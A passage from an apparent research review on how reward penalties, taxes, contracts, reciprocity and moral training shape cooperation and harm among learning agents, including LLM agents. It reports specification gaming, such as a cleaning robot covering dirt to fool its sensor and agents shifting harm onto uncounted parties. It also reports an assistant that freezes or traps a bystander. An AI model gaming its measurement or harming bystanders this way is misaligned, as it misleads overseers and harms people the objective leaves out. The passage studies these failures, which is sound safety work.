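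A harm penalty gives the same threshold. Take as the baseline what the other van would have earned if the first had cooperated. Defecting then does 3 units of harm to a cooperator and 4 to a defector:

$$5 - 3\lambda < 3 \iff \lambda > \tfrac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad 1 - 4\lambda < 0 \iff \lambda > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The thresholds match because both objectives count how much the first van's move changes the other van's outcome. They can differ if harm is measured from another baseline. For example, if harm means leaving the other van with less than the 1 point it gets when both defect, then defecting against a defector does no harm, and no penalty weight makes cooperating the better reply.

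Suppose only the first van has the penalty, with λ = 1. It cooperates every day. The other van learns that defecting now earns 5 instead of 3, so it defects, and the first van gets 0. Without the penalty, each van got 1. The penalty has therefore raised the total from 2 to 5 but left the first van worse off, which a designer who looked only at the total might miss. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object to a whole family of methods, including harm reduction, because agents that restrain themselves have no way to regulate selfish partners.

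### Charging for the harm

A rule that applies to both vans avoids the problem. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities by the cost they impose on others. At the loading bay, a van that defects against a cooperator would pay 3 and keep 2, less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. A van that defects against a defector would pay 4 and end up with −3. Both vans then cooperate, and neither pays any tax.

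For the three routes, a Pigouvian tax works like a penalty weight set by an authority, so a tax of 1 point per unit of harm makes the van take C. According to Ng and colleagues, the authority must know enough to price the harm quite accurately and must be able to make the agents pay. If it undervalued a unit of harm by a fifth, the van would stay on A, pay 4.8 points a day and still do better than on the other routes. The residents would bear all 6 units of harm, and they would receive the tax only if the authority passed it on.

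In a cap-and-trade system, the authority issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, and lets the agents trade them, so it doesn't need to set a price. Suppose two vans work on different streets with the same choice of routes, and each gets three permits. If they don't trade, both take route B and earn 7. If the first van buys the second's permits for 2.5 points, the first can take route A while the second takes route C, and each ends up with 7.5. Ng and colleagues cite the Coase theorem, by which trade leads to a Pareto efficient result for the traders if the authority allocates all the permits and trading costs nothing. In this example, total harm is still 6 units, but the residents of the first street now bear all of it.

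Both systems treat the amount of harm as known. Mechanism design, the study of rules for combining private information into a joint decision, deals with the case where only the parties know their own gains and losses. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party reports what every option is worth to it, and the mechanism picks the option $a^*$ with the highest total. Under the usual payment rule, the pivot rule, party $i$ pays

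$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*)$$

The first term is the best the others could have done without party $i$, and the second is how well they do with party $i$ present. Each party therefore pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose the firm and the residents use this rule to choose a route, and a unit of harm is worth 1 point. On a busy day, when route A is worth 12 to the firm, A has the highest total, 12 − 6 = 6. The residents would have suffered no harm without the firm, so the firm pays 6 and keeps 6, one more than it would have earned from C. On an ordinary day, when A is worth 10, the mechanism picks C. If the firm lied and reported 12, it would get route A, pay 6 and keep only 4, so it would lose a point by lying. Under every mechanism of this type, honest reporting is at least as good as any lie.

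The pivot rule also charges the victims. On the ordinary day, the firm earns 5 instead of the 10 it would have earned without the residents, so the residents pay 5 to avoid 6 units of harm. A Pigouvian tax would have charged them nothing. Ng and colleagues state a theorem that no honest participant ends up with a loss, but it requires every valuation to be non-negative, a condition that people who stand to be harmed do not meet.

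Ng and colleagues combine such payments with a very general model of learning, in which agents can use different algorithms, plan over different horizons and face an environment that depends on the whole history. They cite a result about repeated games in which agents keep updating their beliefs about each other's strategies and respond optimally. If each agent has given some probability to the strategies the others actually use, the agents will approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. That equilibrium can be a bad one, such as mutual defection at the loading bay, so the payments have to change the game. An agent that is still learning may also report its values honestly but be wrong about them.

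### A tax planner that learns

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, let a learning agent set the taxes. They define the externality of agent $i$'s action as the fall in total expected return when $i$ departs from the best joint action and everyone else keeps to it:

$$E_i = Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the total return of all agents, $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the best joint action, and $\mathbf{a}^*_{-i}$ is the same without agent $i$'s part.

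The total includes the agent's own gain, so this quantity differs from the harm done to others. At the loading bay, one defection lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the externality is 1, although the other van loses 3. A tax of 1 would leave the defector with 4, which is still more than it would get by cooperating. The paper also adds the externality to the agent's reward, whereas a tax would have to subtract it.

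The method itself doesn't compute this formula. A central planner sees the full state and everyone's actions, and sets a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance rate $\delta_i$ for each agent at every step. Agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ then changes by

$$F_i = -\theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j$$

The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, with a penalty if taxes and allowances do not balance. Hua and colleagues prove that a planner that maximises total reward arrives at something "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal tax. The proof leaves out the agents' influence on each other, which is what makes a social dilemma hard, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from experiments.

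One of these is the Escape Room. An agent that opens the door earns 10 points, but the door opens only if enough of the others are pulling a lever. An agent loses 1 point whenever it changes position without opening the door, so nobody wants to pull the lever. The best total is 9 with two agents, one of whom must pull the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull it. Agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely. With LOPT, they reached the best totals and finished in a single step, because the planner taxed the agent that got out and rewarded those at the lever. For instance, if the planner took half of the 10 points and gave them to the lever-puller in the two-agent game, the agents would end up with 5 and 4.

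The harder test was Cleanup, a gridworld in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Waste builds up in the water supply and stops the apples growing, but cleaning it up earns no points. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best possible total on both a small and a larger map. With five agents on a much larger map, it outperformed the three methods it was compared with. In one episode, one agent cleaned full time, two divided their time, and two only picked apples. The pickers paid heavy taxes and the cleaner received large allowances.

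These results assume a planner that sees everything and can alter every agent's reward. Independent firms would have to grant it that power. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.

### Adding others' rewards to an agent's own

A designer who controls only one agent can change that agent's objective. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied when this pays. Their prosocial agent maximises

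$$U_i = (1-\alpha) R_i + \alpha R_j$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ its partner's. A value of α = 0.5 counts both equally. At the loading bay, the threshold of $w = 2/3$ corresponds to α = 0.4.

They also studied a different game, the Stag Hunt, in which two players can each hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. In one version, hunting together earns each player 2, foraging earns 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone earns a low payoff $g$. If both hunt, neither gains by switching, so mutual hunting is already stable. But mutual foraging is also stable, and it is safer. With $g = -2$, a selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability at least 0.75. With α = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.375, because a player who forages now also counts the loss to a partner who hunts alone.

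Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that as either player becomes more prosocial, the players end up hunting together from a wider range of starting beliefs. A player can therefore raise its own long-run payoff by being prosocial. In experiments with the simple two-player game, making one player prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In a gridworld version where the stag chased the nearest player, making only one prosocial helped little, because even a prosocial player learned to avoid the stag. In the simple game with five players, making one player prosocial greatly improved the outcome if the others played only with that player, but had little effect if everyone played with everyone. In another game, where a project's success depended on its least hard-working member, coordination stayed poor even when all five players were prosocial.

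The result does not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, an agent does best by hunting if its partner hunts, but in the prisoner's dilemma it does best by defecting even if its partner cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited there. They also note that if an agent has little effect on others' rewards, including those rewards mostly adds noise and slows learning. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which the whole team shares a single reward and agents cannot tell from it whose action earned it.

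### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained agents to dislike unequal rewards instead. They adapted a formula from behavioural economics:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

In a game with $N$ agents, the α term lowers an agent's utility when others earn more than it does, a simple model of envy, and the β term lowers it when others earn less, a simple model of guilt. Rewards arrive at different times in a long game, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards count less.

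At the loading bay, a van with the guilt term scores $5 - 5\beta$ when it defects against a cooperator, so it prefers to cooperate if β is above 0.4. It still prefers to defect against a defector, because cooperating would earn nothing and might add envy. Guilt this strong therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. The guilt term protects the van better than a large harm penalty does but, unlike that penalty, doesn't guarantee cooperation.

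In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term learned to cooperate, and two of the five consistently cleared large amounts of waste. An agent that has picked more apples than the others can shrink the gap quickly by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow for everyone. Free-riders also benefit from those apples. Hughes and colleagues describe agents with the guilt term as "quite exploitable", and cooperation required a large share of the population to have the term.

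Envy worked better in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick an area clean. Agents there could fine each other, and each fine took 1 unit of reward from the sender and 50 from the target. One envious agent in five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined those who picked too many. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the fines worked because they came right when agents overpicked. But the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines, so the agents preserved the apples partly by harming each other.

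In a smaller experiment, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed any apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Agents with the envy term pressed the button even though doing so earned nothing. An objective that depends on others' rewards can therefore make an agent more harmful than a selfish one if the agent gains from others' losses.

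### Sharing actual rewards

A prosocial or guilty agent gets its extra reward from the designer, and a self-interested firm has no obvious reason to train one. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose contracts under which agents hand over part of their actual rewards. They call a game a strict social dilemma if each player always earns more by defecting, each defection always lowers the total, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A contract resolves the dilemma if it makes the best joint outcome dominant, meaning each player does best by playing its part whatever the others do.

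Suppose each van keeps a share $s$ of its payoff and gives the rest to the other. A van facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and $5s$ by defecting. A van facing a defector earns $5(1-s)$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is dominant if $s$ is below 3/5, so each van has to give away just over two-fifths of its payoff. At exactly 3/5, the other's payoff counts for two-thirds as much as the van's own, the same ratio as before. Unlike a harm penalty, the transfer also protects a cooperator facing a defector, because the cooperator receives 2 of the defector's 5 points instead of nothing.

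Willis and colleagues start from a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives 3 to the other player. Both players can then keep up to three-quarters of their rewards. With more players, the result depends on who affects whom. If a cooperator's 3 points are split equally among all the others and everyone shares equally, each of $n$ players can keep at most $3/(n+2)$ of its rewards, which is 3/5 with three players and 1/4 with ten. If all 3 points go to the next player in a circle, each player needs to give rewards only to the player who helps it, and everyone can keep three-quarters however large the circle is.

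The smallest sufficient transfer therefore also measures how hard a dilemma is. The method requires a currency that all players value equally and a way to enforce the contract, such as a court or a program that pays automatically. It can reward players only for avoiding harm to others who have signed the contract.

### Returning help and harm

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need a contract. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A van that defects once against it gains 2 today. If the van goes back to cooperating tomorrow, it earns 0 instead of 3 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and after that both cooperate again. With a discount factor γ, defecting once is unprofitable if $3\gamma > 2$, or γ > 2/3. Defecting for good is unprofitable whenever γ > 1/2, so γ must be above 2/3 to deter both. This equals the threshold for the penalty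 weight because retaliation makes the van lose, a day later, the same 3 units that it made the other player lose.

Willis and colleagues point out that this logic fails if both vans know which day is the last. Neither can retaliate after that day, so both defect on it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

Zhou and colleagues built reciprocity into the reward, so that an agent can learn it in games where no single move counts as cooperating. Their agents, called Reciprocators, estimate how much each action by another agent raises or lowers their own expected return, and how much their own actions affect the other's. The balance $B$ grows with help received and shrinks with help given:

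$$B_t = B_{t-1} + \big(\text{effect on the Reciprocator} - \text{effect on the other agent}\big)$$

At each step, the Reciprocator earns an extra reward equal to the old balance times the effect of its current action on the other agent. After the other agent harms it, the balance is negative, so harming that agent in return earns a positive reward. Returning help or harm also moves the balance towards zero, which limits retaliation.

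In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs recorded as losses, two ordinary, selfish learners scored −1.98 each, and two Reciprocators scored −1.06 each. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, they scored −1.03 and −1.06, so the ordinary learner had learned to cooperate. MFOS, a more elaborate method that trains on many repeated runs against its opponent, scored −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS did only slightly better than its opponent, −0.98 to −1.06.

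Those scores come from a version in which agents learn from an exact formula for the game. When they learned from sampled play, the Reciprocator's behaviour cycled. The ordinary learner's measured influence fell towards zero once it became predictable, so the extra reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The learner then defected more, its influence rose, and cooperation returned. The method also assumes that every agent can observe the others' actions and rewards, which rival firms would be unlikely to allow.

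A more basic limit on reciprocity is that an agent in a large system may never meet the same partner again, as *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out. Under indirect reciprocity, agents instead help those who have helped others. This requires information about strangers, which the paper's language-model agents share through gossip.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models already have habits from earlier training when they play these games. In tests reported in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds when shown one past round, but in only 25% when shown eighty. A high rate of cooperation after moral training is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, unless the same model cooperated less before it. It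 is also unclear how stable these habits are. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with a moral context, and found that they often dropped the moral norm when following it lowered their payoff.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained such habits directly, using reinforcement learning on Gemma2-2b, a small open model, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was utilitarian, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another was deontological, a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. At the loading bay, a penalty of more than 2 would make cooperating the better reply to a cooperator. The penalty would not apply against a defector, so the van could still protect itself by defecting. The utilitarian reward lacks this protection because it gives the other player's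 payoff a weight of 1, which favours cooperating with everyone.

Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play picked up in earlier training on its own payoffs. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games against a partner that moved at random. Some of the learned behaviour carried over, but the model with the utilitarian reward did badly. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to show that a model has learned a moral principle. It trains models on their moral reasoning instead of on their moves alone.

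The strongest evidence here that concern for others can transfer to new settings comes from more recent work. *Pedagogical Games* trained a model with moral rewards on games made only of numbers, with no moral language. The model's harmful actions then fell by up to 35% in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to the games. This improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pool, and not after training on games of reciprocity between pairs. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

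Training can also lower payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) trained models on a curriculum of progressively harder games, and the models' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. A much simpler change, letting each of four agents send one word before a Stag Hunt, raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. This fits the incentives in a Stag Hunt, where an agent that says it will hunt has good reason to do so if the others believe it. The loading bay is a different kind of dilemma, because promising a short stop gives the van no reason to make one.

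Playing with new partners is a harder test for an agent than playing new games. Du and colleagues say that an agent among strangers has to cooperate with those who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for the partner's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, and they defected against one that always defected. In a negotiation game, they cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and avoided exploitation by agents trained selfishly. Each result came from eight training runs, with 256 games per run. However, the partners were few and fairly consistent in either cooperating or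 acting selfishly, and an agent that cooperates for a while before defecting would be harder to recognise.

An agent can also learn to cooperate without a term for the other's payoff. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices of *homo moralis*, a model from economics. This agent gives weight $\kappa$ to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does, and weight $1-\kappa$ to its actual payoff. Defecting against a cooperator at the loading bay scores $5(1-\kappa) + \kappa$, and cooperating scores 3, so the agent cooperates if $\kappa$ is above 1/2. GPT-4o learned to copy choices computed in advance, without reinforcement learning. In later trust and ultimatum games, its actions sometimes disagreed with its stated beliefs.

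Most of these experiments used small or older models, and all of them used games with payoffs that the researchers had specified. In the real world, nobody tells the agent in advance how much its partner will lose.

### A hundred cars in Tennessee

Learned controllers meant to help other road users have had one large test outside simulation. When a driver brakes, the driver behind often brakes harder, and the slowdown can grow into a wave of stop-and-go traffic. A car that keeps a steadier speed can damp the wave for everyone behind it.

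In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium sent 100 partly automated cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville during morning rush hour on five days. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the trial the largest field test of automated vehicles aimed at smoothing traffic. The controlled cars were expected to make up 1–3% of traffic. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tried some controllers built from mathematical models and others developed with AI. One car ran a hand-designed rule described in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023).

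*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains such a controller in a simulator, where a lead car replays a real trip recorded on the same motorway. The learning car follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. Its goal is to absorb the leader's changes of speed so that the cars behind use less energy. The training scenes come from four recorded trips with strong waves, because the controller can't learn anything from smooth traffic.

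This concern for others is one-sided, and it can work on a motorway because the drivers behind benefit just by following and do not have to reciprocate. A driver in the next lane can still exploit the controlled car by moving into the gap it leaves, but the car loses far less from this than a van at the loading bay loses when its partner defects.

The trial showed that these controllers can run in real rush-hour traffic. Measuring how much they helped is harder because it needs a baseline. Researchers can replay the same trip in the simulator with and without the controlled car, but on the road they have to estimate how the same drivers would have driven that morning if the car had not been there. The motorway has nearly 300 roadside cameras that record traffic data for such measurements, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed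 Limit* (2025) uses their data to assess a later system there, in which learning agents set the speed limits.

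## Harm moved to parties the penalty leaves out

All the methods described so far act on recorded harm. A fall in recorded harm shows that the agent does less harm only if the harm signal counts everyone the agent affects and tracks their losses, and the agent has no new action whose harm the signal misses. Otherwise, the result can be displacement, in which recorded harm falls while harm to uncounted parties rises.

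### A fourth route

Suppose the town opens a canal road to vans. Route D along the canal is nearly as fast as route A and passes none of the residents' houses. It does pass people who live on boats, but the firm's harm signal leaves them out because they have no street address.

| Route | Reward | Recorded harm (residents) | Unrecorded harm (boat dwellers) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
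| B | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With a penalty weight λ, A scores 10 − 6λ and D scores 9, so any λ above 1/6 moves the agent from A to D. This switch reduces recorded harm from 6 to 0 but increases total harm from 6 to 8.

Before the canal road opened, λ had to exceed 5/6 to change the agent's choice, because C, which actually spares the residents, gives up 5 points to avoid 6 units of harm. D gives up only 1 point for the same recorded improvement. As λ rises, the agent leaves A for whichever alternative gives up the fewest points per unit of recorded harm avoided, and moving a nuisance can take far fewer points than getting rid of it. Raising λ further doesn't help, because D scores 9 at every weight.

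The other methods do no better. On the recorded figures, D dominates both B and C, so a Pareto front would contain only A and D, and D would seem to avoid much of the harm for little loss of reward. On the full figures, A dominates D. A limit of 3 units per episode selects D, and so does strict priority for reducing harm. With an average budget of 3, the best policy is now a coin toss between A and D, which earns 9.5 and does 7 units of harm a day, more than A alone.

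Including the boat dwellers in the penalty solves the problem only if the penalty for harming them is large enough. If the penalty on residents' harm is high enough to rule out A, the agent prefers C to D only when the penalty for each unit of harm to the boat dwellers is more than half a point.

Displacement does not always increase total harm. If D did only 2 units of harm to the boat dwellers, total harm would fall from 6 to 2, and some people would accept that. Displacement also differs from neglect. If route A had always run past the boats, an agent with no penalty would harm the boat dwellers too, so the penalty would not be the cause.

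The firm's list of counted parties was complete until the canal road opened, because A, B and C affect only residents. Whether a list covers everyone depends on what the agent can do, so a new road, tool or permission can make it incomplete.

### A signal that matches the loss exactly

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small case in which the second premise holds exactly. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean, so its reading rises by 1 whether the robot picks up dirt or covers it with a rug. The true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin. A robot trained on the sensor's reading covered two dirty cells and put no dirt in the bin.

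Osei then charged the robot for each cell it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. Dirt that the sensor no longer sees must be under a rug, in the robot's hold or in the bin, so in every episode

$$\text{rise in sensor reading} = \text{deliveries} + \text{recorded cost}$$

The retrained robot covered nothing, delivered two units of dirt and was still carrying a third when time ran out. The identity also means that a hard cap of $K$ on the cost would guarantee at least as many deliveries as the rise in the reading minus $K$. (Osei gives the first robot's rise as 2, although its final reading of 23 is 3 above the starting 20. A third cell, picked up and never delivered, would account for the difference and keep the identity true.)

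This worked because Osei had designed the gridworld and knew both ways the robot could cheat. The experiment has no third party, such as a neighbour. If it had one, and the robot could also sweep dirt under the neighbour's door, the reading would rise with no delivery and no penalty, and the neighbour would be left with the dirt.

The penalty alone was also not enough in practice. Covering dirt takes one action, but delivering it properly takes a long sequence that random exploration seldom finds, so Osei filled half of each training batch with demonstrations of proper cleaning. For the same reason, training could favour displacing harm wherever that is simpler than remedying it.

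Even a signal that fits well in training may stop fitting when the environment changes. This risk applies to every signal that ignores counterfactuals, according to the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

### What incentive theory predicts

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers could also raise the scores without teaching anything. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher giving pupils test answers.

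In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer values the result at $B(t_1, t_2)$ but can measure only the first task. If the worker puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay per unit of measured performance is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Subscripts on $B$ and $C$ mark derivatives, $r$ is the worker's risk aversion and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. With exact measurement the denominator is 1, so the best rate is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

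Suppose a unit of basic teaching is worth 6 and a unit of higher-level teaching is worth 8. If each unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of higher-level teaching, the best rate is 6 − 4 = 2. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives 6 − 8 = −2, and the school should discourage basic teaching, even though that is the task it can measure. When the two tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate goes up.

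Holmstrom and Milgrom also give conditions under which there should be no incentive. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities, the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome whatever it is spent on, and the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The best linear contract is then a fixed payment, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for speed would draw all the effort into speed.

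The example with four routes shows the same result. If each unit of harm to anyone subtracts 1 point, A is worth 4 to society, C is worth 5 and D is worth 1. A designer who cannot measure harm to the boat dwellers gets A with any λ below 1/6 and D with any λ above it, so no penalty is better for society than one large enough to change the route.

A fixed payment works because a builder with no bonus at stake is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. A reinforcement learning agent has no comparable willingness to protect parties whose harm its reward doesn't count. With λ at 0, it avoids harming the boat dwellers only because route A earns 1 point more than route D.

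A restriction may work better. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that constraints can substitute for incentives, and that employers use them most where performance is hard to assess. If the town closes the canal road to vans again, any λ above 5/6 produces route C. The town has to know that vans on the canal road do serious harm, but it doesn't have to measure the harm.

Their advice on job design could also help. They recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A delivery firm could let a trained agent choose speeds on approved roads, where the firm can record most of the harm, and have a person choose the roads.

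### Optimisation without a limit

In that model, the worker's rising cost of effort eventually stops the shift from one task to the other. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) leaves out this cost. Its world has $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. A resource constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits the feasible states, and $C$ increases with every attribute, so at the limit more of one means less of another. Each attribute $k$ also has a floor, $b_k$. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the proxy as far as it can.

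If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That alone may not be a disaster. The main theorem gives the conditions for one:

- For every utility level $u$, the feasible states that give the person at least $u$ must form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
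- The floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough.

When the first condition holds, fully optimising any continuous, increasing proxy that leaves something out eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level $u$, however low, or below it, provided the floor is low enough for that proxy and that $u$. When the first condition fails, this is not guaranteed for some proxies.

For example, let $x$ be quiet for residents and $y$ quiet for boat dwellers, on a scale that can go below zero, with $x + y \le 10$. Let the person's utility be $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, so that each extra unit of quiet matters less than the one before. An even split of 5 and 5 gives a utility of about −0.01. A robot that counts only $x$ moves to 12 and −2, where utility is −7.4, and then to 15 and −5, where it is −148. If boat dwellers' quiet cannot fall below −2, utility falls no further than −7.4. If utility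 is simply $x + y$, every division of the 10 units is equally good, so the robot does no damage however far it goes. The compactness condition rules out utilities like $x + y$.

The theorem covers a robot that can keep transferring a shared resource without end, so it doesn't cover a choice among four delivery routes. It also covers only losses that the person in the model cares about. A firm indifferent to boat dwellers would lose nothing, by its own standards, from leaving them out of the penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the preferences of several people to later work.

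They propose three remedies, and for these they also assume that the person's utility $U$ is concave, that $C$ is convex, and that both are smooth.

In the first remedy, the robot keeps every omitted attribute as it was. If the proxy is the person's true utility with those attributes held constant, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This would rule out route D, but the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things. General side-effect penalties are meant to do something similar, but some lead to the interference that Krakovna and colleagues found.

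The second remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At each review, the person picks the attributes where a unit of the shared resource adds most to utility. The robot then improves the person's utility as long as the state stays close to where it was at the review, so it must change the world slowly relative to the reviews. It must also take from omitted attributes only to serve the proxy. If the robot may destroy things for a negligible gain, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off at once.

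Neither remedy alone is guaranteed to reach the best feasible state. The third remedy combines them. At each review, the person selects the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while keeping everything else fixed. This method converges to the best feasible state, but it requires the assumptions of both earlier remedies.

The reviews depend on the person seeing the whole state and knowing how much each attribute matters. They therefore help with a party that the designer knows about but could not fit into the objective, though they will not add the boat dwellers if nobody has noticed them.

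### An assistant and a bystander

In both theories, serving what the objective counts costs something that it leaves out. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens when an assistant learns to help one user while a bystander shares the same space. They measured empowerment, which is how much an agent's own actions determine where it ends up. For agent $i$ in state $s$, over $H$ steps,

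$$E_i^H(s; \pi_A) = I\big(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\big)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the state $H$ steps later from knowing agent $i$'s actions. Empowerment is 2 bits if four equally likely actions lead to four different places, and 0 if they all lead to the same place, even if that place is pleasant. Computing empowerment doesn't require knowing what the bystander wants.

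An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's discounted total of empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. The researchers' theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often, in discounted terms, the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most that everything else the assistant does can add to the bystander's empowerment. The bystander loses overall if

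$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon$$

For example, with $\eta = 5$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the bystander loses at least 0.2. This bound follows almost directly from the definition of $\varepsilon$, which the proof uses to cover every offsetting effect. The bound shows what kind of action to look for, but not how often a trained assistant will choose it.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a 5×5 gridworld with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to their own goals. The researchers trained the assistant twice in each layout, once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

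| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker kinds of assistant but a large one for the two stronger kinds. More ability did not always mean more disempowerment, and Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap in the last row. The assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant had already allowed for this interference, because it calculated the user's prospects assuming that the bystander moves at random.

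In the layouts where bystanders lost the most, they lost influence in several ways. One assistant could push boxes but not pull them back, and it ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third left a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. With inaction as the baseline, this last case would not count as harm.

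The percentages compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random. The random assistant pushes boxes and may freeze the bystander too, so this isn't the same as a comparison with no assistant. A rate of 27% means that in the other 73 layouts the trained assistant was no worse for the bystander than a random one. The estimate of empowerment is also rough, because it varies only the agent's first action and then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. It therefore measures how restricted the bystander is in the situations the assistant creates, but not how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

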